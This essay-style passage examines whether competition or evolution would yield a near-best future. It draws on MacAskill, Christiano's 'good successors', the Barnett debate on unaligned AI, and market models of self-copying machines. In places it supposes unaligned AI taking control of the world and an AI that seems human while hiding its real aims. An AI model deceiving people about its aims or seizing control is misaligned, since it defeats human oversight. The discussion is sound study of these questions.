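A commenter on Muehlhauser and Goertzel's first dialogue wrote that someone who knew only about chimpanzees might have expected their intelligent descendants to invent arranged marriage and boxing gloves. Instead, some became hermits, painters and composers. The commenter was trying to reconstruct why Goertzel might expect abstract ideas to take over the motives of other intelligent minds too. When someone objected that this had happened only once, the commenter replied that an "embarrassingly naive" use of Laplace's rule of succession gave a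 two-thirds chance of it happening again.

Laplace's rule estimates the chance of another success, after *s* successes in *n* trials, as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One success in one trial gives two-thirds. But this estimate is valid only if someone would have recorded a failure. If only a successful species could have asked the question, the single trial carries no information, and the estimate stays at one half, its value before any trials.

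### A record from other conditions

Even a reliable trend can end when conditions change, as they do in Bostrom's scenarios of outsourced minds and endless work. The way evolution produced human motives is another reason to expect a break. Evolution gave people separate desires for company, sex, food and their children's safety, which led to descendants in the past, rather than the abstract aim of having as many descendants as possible. Much of what people value depends on their having these separate desires. A parent, for example, can love a child without aiming to pass on genes.

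In *On Evolved Values* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson predicts that with enough further evolution, our descendants will know directly and abstractly that they simply value having more descendants. He thinks this aim would guide them better across varied environments than a collection of older desires. If he is right, the valuable things evolution has produced so far come from animals that could not yet grasp what selection rewarded. Competition among agents that can grasp it might produce something much closer to Carlsmith's locusts.

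Kindness towards strangers may be another product of conditions that no longer exist. Carl cites Greg Cochran's argument that people help animals and the distant poor because of tendencies that evolved in small groups, where most of those who received help were relatives or regular partners. These tendencies now lead people to make sacrifices for strangers who will never repay them, so Cochran argues that a more selective altruism would outcompete them. timtyler accepted that altruism based on small groups of kin would eventually die out, but thought reputation would more than make up for it, because it already helps strangers on distant continents to cooperate.

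Reputation might protect animals too, if people who treat them well look like trustworthy partners. But Carl points out that agents able to show each other their source code would not need to signal trustworthiness this way.

timtyler's other evidence was recent moral progress. He cited Steven Pinker's work on the decline of violence and on changing attitudes to women, gay people and animals. According to Carl, Hanson attributes much of this progress to wealth and reduced competition, which allow people to return to the ideals of foragers. Hanson expects much of it to collapse if minds that copy themselves quickly make the world poor and fiercely competitive again. On his explanation, the last few centuries show what people do when competition becomes weaker, so they are no reason to want more of it.

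### Judges that evolution made

Like Forethought, one of timtyler's critics suspected that present norms look like progress only to people who already hold them. A defender could avoid this problem with a standard that does not depend on human taste. In *Evolutionary Success*, McShea (2023) considers the idea that evolution supplies its own standard, as tennis does. Success in tennis means winning, because winning is built into the rules and the players' psychology. On this view, organisms succeed by surviving and reproducing.

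If survival is the standard, every outcome of evolution counts as a success, because whatever survives meets it, even the plague that kills all mammals in one of Bostrom's examples. People need some other standard to call evolution's results good, and the standards they have come from minds that evolution shaped.

An intelligent species of spider might prize patience and solitude and find affection slightly disgusting. Its philosophers could look back on their own history and conclude that evolution had been moving towards the good all along. If every intelligent species tends to approve of its own main traits, human approval of human traits is no better evidence that evolution moves towards the good than the spiders' approval of theirs.

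A *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of such evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Suppose the probability that humans would approve of their own main traits is 98 per cent if evolution tends towards value, and 95 per cent if it does not. The ratio is 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, so their approval should raise a 30 per cent credence that evolution tends towards value to only about 31 per cent.

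Independent judges would provide much better evidence. Suppose they had an 80 per cent chance of approving if evolution tends towards value and a 10 per cent chance if it does not. The likelihood ratio would then be eight, and their approval would raise the same credence from 30 to about 77 per cent.

People condemn some of their evolved traits, such as jealousy and contempt for outsiders, so human judgement may be partly independent of the process that shaped it. Another explanation is that some evolved feelings conflict with others, as when sympathy makes a person ashamed of being cruel. But if human judgement is independent enough to count as evidence, the evidence is mixed, because people approve of some of evolution's products and condemn others.

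In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street used a related observation to argue against moral realism. She argued that selection has strongly influenced what people value, and that realists must explain how this influence relates to truths about value that are independent of what people value. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence if human values were roughly correct. Realists could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who perceived these truths. Street thinks a better explanation is that parents who felt they had reason to care for their children left more descendants, whether or not the feeling matched any independent truth.

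Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of creatures that value things. If so, there is no independent standard of value that evolution could have led humans toward or away from. Humans may still have good reason, from their own standpoint, to prefer a future with love in it. But they cannot treat the match between their values and their nature as a sign that evolution leads to what is good.

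The realist David Enoch replied in 2010 that the match between our evolved beliefs about value and the truth need not be a coincidence. Suppose that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushes creatures towards survival, and towards believing that what helps them survive is good. Their beliefs about value will then often be roughly true, even though the truth did not cause them. Critics object that selection would have led us to believe Enoch's premise, that survival is good, whether or not it was true.

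If Enoch's reply succeeds, it gives people a reason to trust their judgement that love is valuable. They could then say that evolution has produced something good at least once, but they would not know whether this was luck or whether it would continue. His premise also does not imply that every winner is good on balance, since a pathogen's survival could be somewhat good and still do far more harm.

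*Why evolution doesn't explain value* (Love of All Wisdom, 2011) argues that accounts of what causes value judgements miss the point, because a cause is not the only kind of explanation. That is a fair warning against concluding from love's origins that love is worthless. The likelihood ratio implies only that approval is weak evidence of value when people would probably have approved whether or not the thing was valuable.

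### Traits that evolved more than once

The best evidence against luck is *convergent evolution*, in which distant lineages separately evolve similar traits. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago, yet some crows make tools and solve problems in ways that resemble those of apes. Octopuses, which are much more distant relatives of both, can learn to open jars, and a few in captivity have repeatedly blown a floating bottle around their tank with jets of water, which looks like play. Lasting bonds between mates are common in birds and have also evolved in some mammals, such as prairie voles.

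The observation selection effect largely does not apply to these cases, because humans could exist without clever crows or playful octopuses. Suppose a biologist examines ten distant lineages, leaving out our own, and finds flexible problem-solving in two. The probability of exactly two is about 30 per cent if each lineage has a 20 per cent chance of evolving it, and about 0.4 per cent if each has a one per cent chance. The finding favours the 20 per cent hypothesis by roughly 70 to one, which makes it far stronger evidence than human approval of human traits.

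The real evidence is weaker than this because the lineages are not fully independent. They inherited nerve cells or the genes for making them, and they evolved on the same planet. Observers are also more likely to live on planets where minds evolve easily, so Earth may have more clever lineages than most planets with life. Only humans have produced symphonies or moral philosophy, so convergence gives little evidence about whether those would evolve again.

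Convergent evolution is evidence that competition under conditions like Earth's probably tends to produce problem-solving, and perhaps play and attachment. A trait found both in long-lived social animals and in octopuses, which live mostly alone and die young, is more likely to survive a change of conditions than one that depends on a single way of life. Still, none of these animals could redesign its own motives, as future competitors might.

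A trait that evolves repeatedly is not necessarily good. Venom and parasitism have each evolved independently dozens of times, so the evidence that competition will produce more play is also evidence that it will produce more parasites, as it did in Tierra. Judging whether play is good requires a theory of value, and for a hedonist the answer would also depend on whether the octopus enjoyed playing.

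### What the record cost

Selection works because some organisms leave fewer descendants than others, and many die young and leave none. For most of human history, perhaps half of all children died before adulthood. In many fish and insects, as in Ng's lobsters, nearly all the young die before adulthood.

An essay on Read the Sequences, an online collection, describes humans as "one hell of a lot nicer than the process that produced us". Evolution produced elephants, for instance, that starve to death when they run out of teeth. The comparison offers some hope, because a process with cruel results can still produce kind creatures. But human kindness is a poor measure of evolution's whole history, most of which happened to other animals before humans existed.

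Two histories with the same number of early deaths can differ in whether they are good or bad overall, depending partly on how early in life animals begin to feel. Suppose that each pair of fish produces 100 hatchlings. Two live to breed, and each of their lives is worth four units. The other 98 die early, and each of their short lives counts as minus 0.1. The total is 8 minus 9.8, or −1.8. If half of the 98 die before they can feel anything, the total becomes 8 minus 4.9, or 3.1. Models of pleasure and pain also leave open whether the good outweighed the bad.

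Each further round of competition would bring more of these losses, unless the competitors had found a way to fail without suffering. So even if the past losses were needed to produce minds able to prevent such losses in future, as a defender of evolution might argue, that would be a reason to value those minds if they used the ability, not to prolong the competition.

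## How likely great value is when nobody aims at it

Evolution has produced love and play, so competition can produce good things. The claim that it would produce most of the possible good is much stronger. The star system in the first section was good on balance but achieved only two per cent of its possible value, because most of its colonies had no reason to produce anything good.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, written for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider a future in which nobody tries to bring about what is best. They argue that if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for such a world to end up in that range. Anyone who expects this outcome needs to explain why it would not be a coincidence.

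In *Better Futures*, the collection that includes this essay, MacAskill (2025) compares each future with a "best feasible" one, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. This report calls a future *near-best* if it achieves most of that value. MacAskill calls such a future "mostly great" and reserves "near-best" for 90 per cent or more. He measures value by comparing futures with gambles, so a future has half the value of the best one if it is as good as a gamble with equal chances of the best one and extinction.

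A thing can be rare among the possibilities and still be common in the world. Skyscrapers are common because people design them, but design isn't always necessary. Natural selection produced wings more than once, without anyone aiming at them, because flying helped animals reproduce. Forethought also imagines sailors who don't care about reaching a certain island but get paid only if they do their jobs. In both cases, something rewards hitting the target. Expecting a near-best future from unconstrained competition requires a similar link between winning and being good, one strong enough to favour the best futures over those that are merely better than nothing.

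### Why the best futures may be rare

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives, nature recovers, and there is little suffering among animals or machines. This future could still lack most of the achievable value, in ways its inhabitants might never notice, even though many people would consider it almost as good as a future could be.

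A good society could still miss most of the possible value by being too small, for example. Our descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to the resources that go into good lives, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. Unconstrained competitors would probably avoid this mistake, because they would fill every galaxy they could reach, but they might not use those galaxies to support good lives.

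Suppose competing agents run a trillion digital workers, each for one short job, and each worker's life contains three units of wellbeing. On the *total view*, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, these lives are worth three trillion units. On a *critical-level view*, a life makes the world better only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive level. If that level is ten, each life counts as minus seven, and the trillion lives make the world worse by seven trillion units. Competition would determine how long workers live, regardless of which view is correct.

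Some uses of resources may also be far better than others. MacAskill quotes Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. MacAskill doubts that Russell would have done so, but thinks that very different minds might have experiences far better than any human's. In a survey he cites, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence, because people may be poor judges of such ratios and intensity is not the same as value.

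If a few uses of resources are far better than the rest, choosing at random loses nearly all the possible value. Suppose that one use of a star in a thousand produces 1,000 units of value and the rest produce one unit each. Random use would then produce about two units per star on average, or 0.2 per cent of the maximum. If value adds up across stars, the best future would repeat the best arrangement everywhere. Competition may also repeat one arrangement everywhere, but it would be the one that spreads fastest.

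### Value as a product of factors

MacAskill offers a simple model in which the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. Ten factors at 0.8 give a value of about 0.11, and ten at 0.5 give about 0.001. If value were the average of the factors instead, the same futures would be worth 0.8 and 0.5. In the product model, one very low score makes the total low even if every other score is high. In MacAskill's example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which gives an average of 0.78 but a product of 0.02.

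These figures compare each future with a perfect one, which may not be feasible. If the best feasible future scored 0.95 on all ten factors, it would be worth 0.60, and the future that scored 0.8 on all ten would be worth 18 per cent as much.

MacAskill also lets the scores vary at random. With five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average future is worth about 0.03, and one in a thousand is worth more than 0.48. If 0.48 is the best feasible value, only about 1.5 per cent of futures are worth at least half that.

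Multiplication suits some factors better than others. The total wellbeing in a population is the number of lives multiplied by their average wellbeing, so if either is zero, the total is zero. It is less clear that the goods on a list, such as knowledge and friendship, should be multiplied together. A lonely scientist's life may contain knowledge but no friendship, and few people would call it worthless.

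The result also depends on the factors being independent. If each of ten independent factors has an even chance of scoring 1 or 0, all ten score 1 in one future out of 1,024, but if a single cause decides them all, this happens half the time. An explanation that removed the coincidence would therefore need a cause that raises every factor together. Competition seems more likely to raise some and lower others, for example by increasing the number of agents while reducing their leisure.

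A more serious objection is that the scores never fall below zero, although a future can be worse than nothing. Suppose the quality of experience runs from −1 to 1, and a future scores −0.5 on this factor and 0.9 on nine others, including scale. The product is about −0.19, and increasing the scale makes it worse. If every quality from −1 to 1 is equally likely whatever the other scores are, the expected value of the future is exactly zero. The formula fails if two factors can be negative, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one, and a world that is both miserable and unjust could then count as good.

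MacAskill says he concentrates on making good futures better, which is why he leaves out negative values. They matter more under unconstrained competition, since competitors may expand whether or not their agents enjoy life. He tentatively estimates that bads such as suffering should count about four to ten times as much as goods such as happiness. If they count four times as much, the star in the first section, with 30 units of good and 10 of bad, has a total value of −10.

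### Views with an easier target

The best futures are a narrow target only on some theories of value. On one view, once there are enough good lives, more of them add very little. Value would then be *bounded*, approaching a maximum that no future can exceed. This has some appeal, because if value is unbounded, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best universe could be better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia.

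Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that most bounded views make the target narrow too. If the bound applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations, anything our descendants do changes the total only slightly. Over such a small range, a curve that eventually flattens out is almost a straight line, so adding twice as many good lives is still almost twice as good. The target is wide only if the bound is low and applies to the value our descendants add.

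It then matters whether one subtracts the bads from the goods before or after applying the bound. The table shows this for the invented star, using a rule under which an amount *x* of good is worth *x*/(*x* + 10), so 10 units reach halfway to the bound. Bads count the same way, with a minus sign.

| Use of the star | Unbounded total | Bound applied to goods and bads separately | Bound applied to the net total |
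|---|---|---|---|
| Best use: 1,000 good, no bad | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Competition: 30 good, 10 bad | 20 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Competition, pain four times as bad: 30 good, 40 bad | −10 | −0.05 | −0.50 |

If the bound applies to the net total, competition achieves about two-thirds of the best possible value instead of two per cent. On this kind of view, perhaps nobody needs to aim at the good, provided that the goods outweigh the bads.

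If the bound applies separately to good and bad, small amounts of bad are enough to prevent a near-best future. Suppose that one common-sense utopia reaches halfway to the upper bound, and that equal amounts of good and bad have equal weight. Then a civilisation with 10²² stars loses about half its value if one of those stars is devoted to suffering as bad as the utopia is good.

Forethought accepts that views which put a low bound on the net total of value make near-best futures easy to reach, but considers these views implausible. On such a view, if a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancelled out the happiness in many other galaxies, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would raise that future from no better than extinction to near-best. A view that bounds only the value our descendants add can also, oddly, rank one option above another even though the second gives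 the universe as a whole at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some.

Someone unsure which theory of value is right could average across theories. In Forethought's example, extinction is worth 0 and the best future is worth 1. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. With equal confidence in all three, its average value is about 0.53, so an easy target seems fairly likely to be good enough.

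But this method assumes that the best future is equally important on every view. Astronomers began to realise around the 1920s that the affectable universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Anyone using this method would then have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its earlier weight, just because that view now implied higher stakes. Forethought finds that absurd. Its preferred methods give the unbounded view more weight in choices among good futures, though it draws no firm conclusion about how to compare theories.

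### Fragile value

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality. He called value "fragile" because losing one part of it can destroy the rest. For instance, people who never got bored might replay one perfect experience forever, and a flourishing civilisation without consciousness would have nobody to enjoy it.

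"An even deeper atheism", an essay by Carlsmith, describes the broader lesson that people often take from Yudkowsky, which is that a powerful agent pursuing slightly wrong values as hard as it can tends to produce a worthless or horrible result. The best argument Carlsmith has seen for this is a version of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure often stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Two things that are correlated in every familiar case can stop being correlated in the extreme cases that only a powerful search would find.

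For example, suppose that a life is worth the square root of comfort times company, and that everyone so far has divided their energy equally between the two. People with 20 units of energy have 10 of each and a life worth 10. People with 100 units have 50 of each and a life worth 50. In all these lives, value equals comfort. But an agent with 100 units that wants only comfort, and can divide its energy differently, will spend all of it on comfort, leaving no company and a life worth zero.

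Katja Grace has pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways for values to be slightly different. In the example above, the agent leaves out company completely. If it instead gave company too little weight, and maximised comfort to the power 0.9 times company to the power 0.1, it would spend 90 units on comfort and 10 on company. The life would be worth 30 out of a possible 50. But if the agent maximised 0.9 times comfort plus 0.1 times company, it would again spend everything on comfort. How much value survives a small mistake depends on what the mistake is and on how the goods combine.

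Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive either, because it leaves open when or why the correlation breaks down. He also notes that it applies to people. A classical utilitarian wants as much happiness as possible, and a negative utilitarian wants as little suffering as possible. They agree about most everyday choices, but at the extreme one would fill the universe with bliss and the other might prefer it empty. Taken far enough, the argument implies that nobody can trust anyone else with the future, or even themselves after reading a book that slightly changes them.

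Selection rewards growth, which is very different from goodness. An optimist about competition need only claim that the two rise together, not that the winners' values are almost exactly right. They may have risen together among human ancestors, whose helpful and curious groups often did well, but evolution was then limited to a small range of designs built from nerve cells. Agents that redesign themselves could search a much larger range, where the fastest-growing design may have none of the traits that used to accompany growth.

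Having many rivals doesn't solve this by itself. If one fills its galaxies with paper clips and another fills its own with staples, the total is no better than if either had won everything. Rivals could help by stopping one another from reaching the extremes, but we would still need a reason to think the outcomes in between would be good.

### What a market guarantees

Adam Smith wrote that we get our dinner from the butcher, the brewer and the baker because they pursue their own interest. Very few people have aimed at making the world rich, but it is far richer than it was a few centuries ago. If the good of the world is the sum of what is good for individuals, perhaps self-interest could lead to a near-best future in the same way.

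The *first welfare theorem* in economics is a precise version of Smith's idea. It applies when no buyer or seller is large enough to affect prices, there is a market for everything anyone cares about, and everyone would always like a little more of something. Under these conditions, when supply equals demand in every market, the outcome is what economists call *efficient*, meaning that no change could give one participant more of what they want without giving another less.

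An efficient outcome need not be good. If an agent that wants only staples owns a galaxy and turns it all into staples, the outcome is efficient, because any other use would give the owner fewer staples. The theorem concerns what the participants want, whatever that is. Minds that nobody has created are not participants, and a sentient machine that someone owns may count only as equipment.

Forethought accepts that, on some theories, self-interest might be enough to produce great value. If only wellbeing matters, and anyone who has a truly good experience tends to recognise that it is good, self-interested people might all end up pursuing the same excellent experiences. But the best experiences may require a very different kind of mind from theirs. A bat can't find out what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat, so it has no selfish reason to create human experiences. Self-interested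 agents also have no reason to create other beings just so that those beings can be happy, and they may have a reason to create servants who are unhappy.

The first welfare theorem also takes the participants as given. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) examines a market in which machines copy themselves. Firms decide how much electricity to give each machine. The machine's software determines how many copies it makes, and the rest of its output goes to consumer goods. In the efficient outcome, each machine makes one copy to replace itself and uses everything else for consumer goods. Small software errors can produce machines that make slightly more copies.

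If buyers can see exactly what software a machine runs, an efficient market can keep greedy machines from multiplying. Their price can fall to zero, so firms that own them lose money by running them enough for them to multiply. If buyers can't tell machines apart, greedy ones get as much electricity as the rest and multiply faster. The only stable outcome is then that machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

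Ely and Szentes's main result is that the same thing happens even if buyers see almost everything. Before each sale, buyers see how many copies the seller's machine made, plus some random error. Suppose the error has a triangular distribution between -0.1 and 0.1, so that errors near the limits are rare. A machine that makes 1.005 copies on average then gives a suspicious reading only about once in 800 times. Even if buyers destroy all its copies whenever that happens, its line grows by about 0.37 per cent per generation, or 42-fold in a thousand generations. A machine that makes 1.05 copies gives a suspicious reading one time in eight, so destroying its copies each time is enough to stop its line from growing. The danger therefore comes from small differences, much as it did for the music lovers.

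The result depends on how errors are distributed and how many readings buyers see. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, even a small excess would show up often enough to make greedy machines shrink. Ely and Szentes also assume that buyers see only one reading at each sale, but buyers who kept records of a whole line of machines could average away most of the error. In the example, the typical error in the average of a thousand readings would be about 0.0013, well below the greedy machine's excess of 0.005.

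The model's pessimistic result concerns human consumption, which is not the same as impartial value. An economy that made nothing but machines might be very good if the machines enjoyed their existence. But neither the efficient market nor the greedy one gives anyone a reason to make machines that enjoy existing, unless enjoyment happens to help them produce.

### Competition to serve a user

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It shows that several rival AI systems, none of which shares the user's aims, can sometimes give the user everything a perfectly loyal system would.

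The paper gives the example of a doctor who consults AI systems made by drug companies. Suppose drug A would do a patient 6 units of good and drug B would do 4. A's maker wants both recovered patients and sales, so it values the drugs at 9 and 1. B's maker values them at 3 and 7. On its own, B's maker would recommend the worse drug. But the average of the two makers' values is 6 and 4, the same as the doctor's own, because their biases cancel out.

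All the weighted averages of a set of aims form its *convex hull*. The theorems require the user's aims to lie in the convex hull of the providers' aims, or close to it. This condition becomes easier to meet as more providers with different biases enter the market.

The simplest result concerns a user who tests all the providers and then deals only with the best one. If the doctor could do better than she does now, at least one provider would also prefer the better outcome, because the weighted average of the providers' aims matches hers. That provider could win her business by offering it, so the market is in equilibrium only when nothing better is left to offer. If the closest weighted average differs from her aims by up to 0.05 for some outcomes, she loses at most 0.1. Other theorems cover a user who consults all the providers, but they require more assumptions about what she can learn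 from them.

Collina and colleagues also tested whether such averages exist. They had a language model rate 1,000 moral scenarios and treated its ratings as the user's values. The model then rated the scenarios again under 100 reworded versions of its instructions, to imitate 100 imperfect attempts to copy those values. The best weighted combination of these 100 sets of ratings had about half the squared error of the best single set. In a second test, on average human ratings of films, the best combination cut the error by about 75 per cent. An unweighted average did worse on the films than the best single version, so the weights matter. Both tests measured agreement with a set of ratings, and in the first test those ratings came from a model rather than from people.

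The theorems are also highly stylised, as Collina and colleagues acknowledge. They assume one user, or many with identical aims, making the best possible use of the information the systems provide. They also assume that the providers commit to how their systems will behave and reach an equilibrium that could be very hard to find.

Even if real markets met these conditions, they would not give anyone a reason to produce goods that neither the providers nor the user wants. Suppose testing drug A causes suffering in a million simulated patients, and the doctor and both companies are indifferent to this. Any weighted average of their aims gives that suffering no weight, so the doctor still gets drug A. For the same reason, nobody would produce an unlisted good unless it happened to accompany something that people paid for.

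If a customer wanted whatever was impartially best, and providers needed her business, competition might lead them to supply it. But the customer would be aiming at the good, so the resulting value would not be accidental. Under unconstrained competition, she would also have to keep enough wealth or power for rivals to want her business, and an agent that could mine galaxies for itself would not need customers.

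### Means that are also good

Forethought also considers an explanation that does not require anyone to care about wellbeing. Some things that are useful for almost any purpose may also be good in themselves. Whatever agents want, they will probably acquire knowledge, build complex systems, achieve feats of engineering and satisfy some preferences. If any of these are intrinsically good, a competitive world will contain value even if nobody pursued them because they were good.

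Forethought replies that people who want something only because it is useful tend to produce less of it than people who want it for its own sake. Someone who wants to own as many books as possible will buy far more than someone who wants to be well read, because they will also buy many that nobody will ever open.

Competing agents might acquire much less knowledge than agents that valued it for its own sake. Suppose that a competing agent has 1,000 units of energy and that spending *k* units on research returns 20√*k* units by improving its machines. Each further unit returns about 10/√*k*, so research beyond 100 units uses more energy than it returns. An agent that loved knowledge could spend all 1,000. If knowledge grows with the square root of the research, the competing agent acquires about 32 per cent of the knowledge that was possible. That is a lot for something nobody values in itself,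 but the share would fall once agents had made most of the useful discoveries, and they would do little research into questions with no practical use.

The prospects are better if value consists of satisfied preferences, because competition favours agents that multiply, and each new agent may have preferences to satisfy. On a desire theory that includes unconscious agents, a galaxy of successful locusts might be worth a great deal. But an agent that wanted to satisfy as many preferences as possible would instead build the simplest minds that can have preferences, give them ones that are easy to satisfy, and satisfy them. This would probably take much less energy per satisfied preference than building a probe. The locust galaxy could therefore be very good on this theory and still achieve only a small fraction of the value that was possible.

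The gap almost disappears if value consists in the spread of self-copying things, because selection more or less favours that spread. Someone who held this view could expect a near-best future without relying on coincidence. But the view counts a plague that spreads widely as good, as does the idea that survival is evolution's own standard of success.

A competitive world does even worse if the most valuable goods are useless, or if some useful things are bad in themselves. Terror that keeps guards alert, for example, is useful but bad in itself, and competition would produce it for the same reason it produces knowledge.

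Forethought concludes that useful goods might make the future very good in absolute terms, but that the link between usefulness and goodness is too weak to make a near-best future likely. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than one per cent of what it could be, and now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent. He raised his estimate partly because some people might aim at what is best and bargain with everyone else, but this cannot happen if nobody aims at what is best.

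The proponent of continuing selection quoted earlier guessed that a future shaped by competition would be about a tenth as good as one that humans controlled. A tenth of MacAskill's estimate is between half a per cent and one per cent of the achievable value. Both figures are guesses, but they show that a future could contain a lot of value and still miss most of what was achievable. If value grows in proportion to resources, half a per cent of what 20 billion galaxies could hold equals the value of 100 million galaxies put to their best possible use.

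## Unsteered and steered futures compared

Whether anyone should try to prevent an unsteered future with half a per cent of the possible value depends on what would replace it. In a *steered future*, the deliberate choices of some agents, rather than selection, explain the long-run course of events. Half a per cent would be terrible by comparison if steering usually led to a just and happy civilisation, but competition might be the better bet if steering usually led to a permanent dictatorship.

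Most of the debate compares AI systems that do what humans want with systems that don't. This differs slightly from comparing steered and unsteered futures, because one AI system with strange aims could take over and steer everything towards them, and millions of obedient systems could compete on behalf of rival owners. Both comparisons still require an estimate of how much humans would achieve if they got their way.

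### Good successors

In his 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", Paul Christiano calls an AI system a *good successor* if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI, meaning AI that tries to do what humans want. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor has to be worth more than 0.9. That is demanding only if the aligned future is very good. If the aligned future would achieve a tenth of the possible value, a good successor would only have to achieve more than nine per cent.

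Christiano distinguishes whether an AI system's welfare matters from whether its aims are good. An AI system that can suffer deserves decent treatment, but people need not be glad if it gets what it wants from the other stars and galaxies. Optimists imagine AI systems as our children, spreading through the universe and making their own strange kind of art. He finds an automated PepsiCo pursuing some strange form of profit just as realistic. Such a system might be better than humans at seeming human, so the sympathy it aroused would be poor evidence about its aims.

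In the comments, Christiano applied this distinction to accidental value. He would not expect significant value even if an AI system wanted a great many objects that turned out to be conscious and to have valuable experiences, because nobody would be designing the objects for their experiences.

Christiano nevertheless thinks some unaligned systems would be good successors, and gives a thought experiment. Engineers simulate a planet like Earth and keep restarting it until evolution produces a civilisation. When that civilisation is slightly less mature than ours, they show it the real world and hand over control. Nobody designed its members to be good, but Christiano appeals to the golden rule, because we would want another civilisation to do this for us. If every civilisation did it, each would give up its home and get a new one elsewhere, which seems better than each accepting a 10 per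 cent risk of extinction.

However, some civilisations would take a new home without giving up their own. Suppose there are 100 worlds, half with generous civilisations and half with selfish ones. If all of them take the gamble, 45 of each kind survive. If the generous ones instead hand their worlds to simulated civilisations chosen at random, half of those worlds go to selfish successors, leaving generous civilisations with 25 worlds and selfish ones with 70. Christiano proposes testing the simulated civilisations first and handing worlds only to generous ones, which would leave generous civilisations with all 50 worlds. A commenter added that the successor must apply the same test to its own successors, since one that gives its world to anybody is little better than one chosen at random.

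Christiano also offers a selfish reason to be generous. People considering the plan can't be sure they aren't in a simulation themselves, with someone outside testing whether they deserve a world. He admits that all this is "completely insane" as a way to build AI, and that it depends on whether the testers could detect a civilisation that only pretended to be generous.

Even if the argument succeeds, it gives limited support to unconstrained competition. Evolution produces the simulated civilisation, but someone then tests it before its members have learned to copy and redesign themselves. Unconstrained competition includes no such test and would continue long after that stage. Someone persuaded by Christiano might hand the galaxy to such a civilisation and still refuse to hand it to whatever won a million years of competition among its software descendants.

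One commenter objected that we would welcome the simulated civilisation only because we expected its values to be somewhat like ours. On this view, unaligned AI is morally valuable when it is actually aligned. The disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. In Christiano's sense, an assistant who buys apples for someone who secretly prefers oranges is aligned, because the assistant is trying to do what that person wants. The simulated people would not be trying to do what we want, so they would be unaligned even if their values closely resembled ours.

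The commenter is right that we need some standard to call a successor good, and that the standard will be ours, but a successor can meet it without sharing our aims. Another commenter proposed testing a successor by asking whether we could imagine wanting what it wants if only inessential facts about us were different. How many successors pass depends on which facts are essential, and the commenter did not claim to know. If having human senses is inessential, a successor devoted to a good that humans can't perceive might pass.

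Christiano guessed that the value of an unaligned system's own flourishing would make up for about 25 per cent of the expected value lost by building it, though he said more thought could move this to zero or above 90 per cent. He still strongly preferred aligned AI, because it would let people keep thinking before they did anything irreversible.

### Whether humans would do much better

Matthew Barnett argued in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) that a total utilitarian has only weak reasons to expect humans to produce more value than unaligned AI systems would. He thinks alignment is clearly good for people alive today, because aligned systems would protect them, but this is separate from how good the long-run future would be.

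Barnett expects sophisticated AI systems to be conscious whether or not they are aligned. A conscious paperclip maximiser might enjoy making paperclips, and he doesn't think its desire for a paperclip is much less worthy than a person's desire for a luxury watch. He also points out that few humans are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, people mostly create conscious beings as a means to something else, such as meat. Many would rather preserve a wilderness than fill it with data centres running happy minds.

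Barnett expects people with aligned AI to use it mainly to make themselves and their families richer. Whether the AI workers were conscious would then depend mainly on whether conscious or unconscious workers were more efficient. The same would be true if unaligned AI systems ran the economy for their own purposes, so he sees no clear reason for the human economy to produce more consciousness.

Two commenters, Ryan and Rohin, disagreed. Ryan thought almost all the value in the future would come from people trying to create it, because a computer running minds designed to have excellent lives could produce far more value than one running minds designed for work. Even a minority of such people might be enough. Suppose people with 10 per cent of the wealth want to do as much good as possible, while the rest compete for status by buying land on Earth and the most attractive stars. The first group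 could then buy most of the universe's computing power cheaply.

Barnett replied that happiness counts just as much if people buy it for themselves. Ryan answered that ten billion people who wanted happiness only for themselves would use the universe's resources very inefficiently, because they would have no reason to create anyone else. Barnett turned this into an argument for unaligned AI, which might have a much larger population with less wealth per individual. Ryan doubted this because he thought AI systems trained by current methods would probably care about outcomes in the world rather than their own experiences.

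Ryan also noted that the richest people devote large fractions of their wealth to what they call altruism. But Forethought estimates that billionaires give away only about six per cent of what their wealth could earn each year. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a five per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion. People much richer than today's billionaires might give more once they had everything they wanted for themselves, but some selfish wants have no limit, such as wanting to own more galaxies than a rival.

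Rohin made a more abstract argument with a toy model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold 1,000 of them, each with equal influence. If one of these is utilitarianism, it has a thousandth of the influence over a future that humans control. Now suppose an AI population also holds 1,000 sets of values, drawn at random from the million. The chance that utilitarianism is among them is one in a thousand, and if it is, it has a thousandth of the influence, so its expected influence is one millionth.

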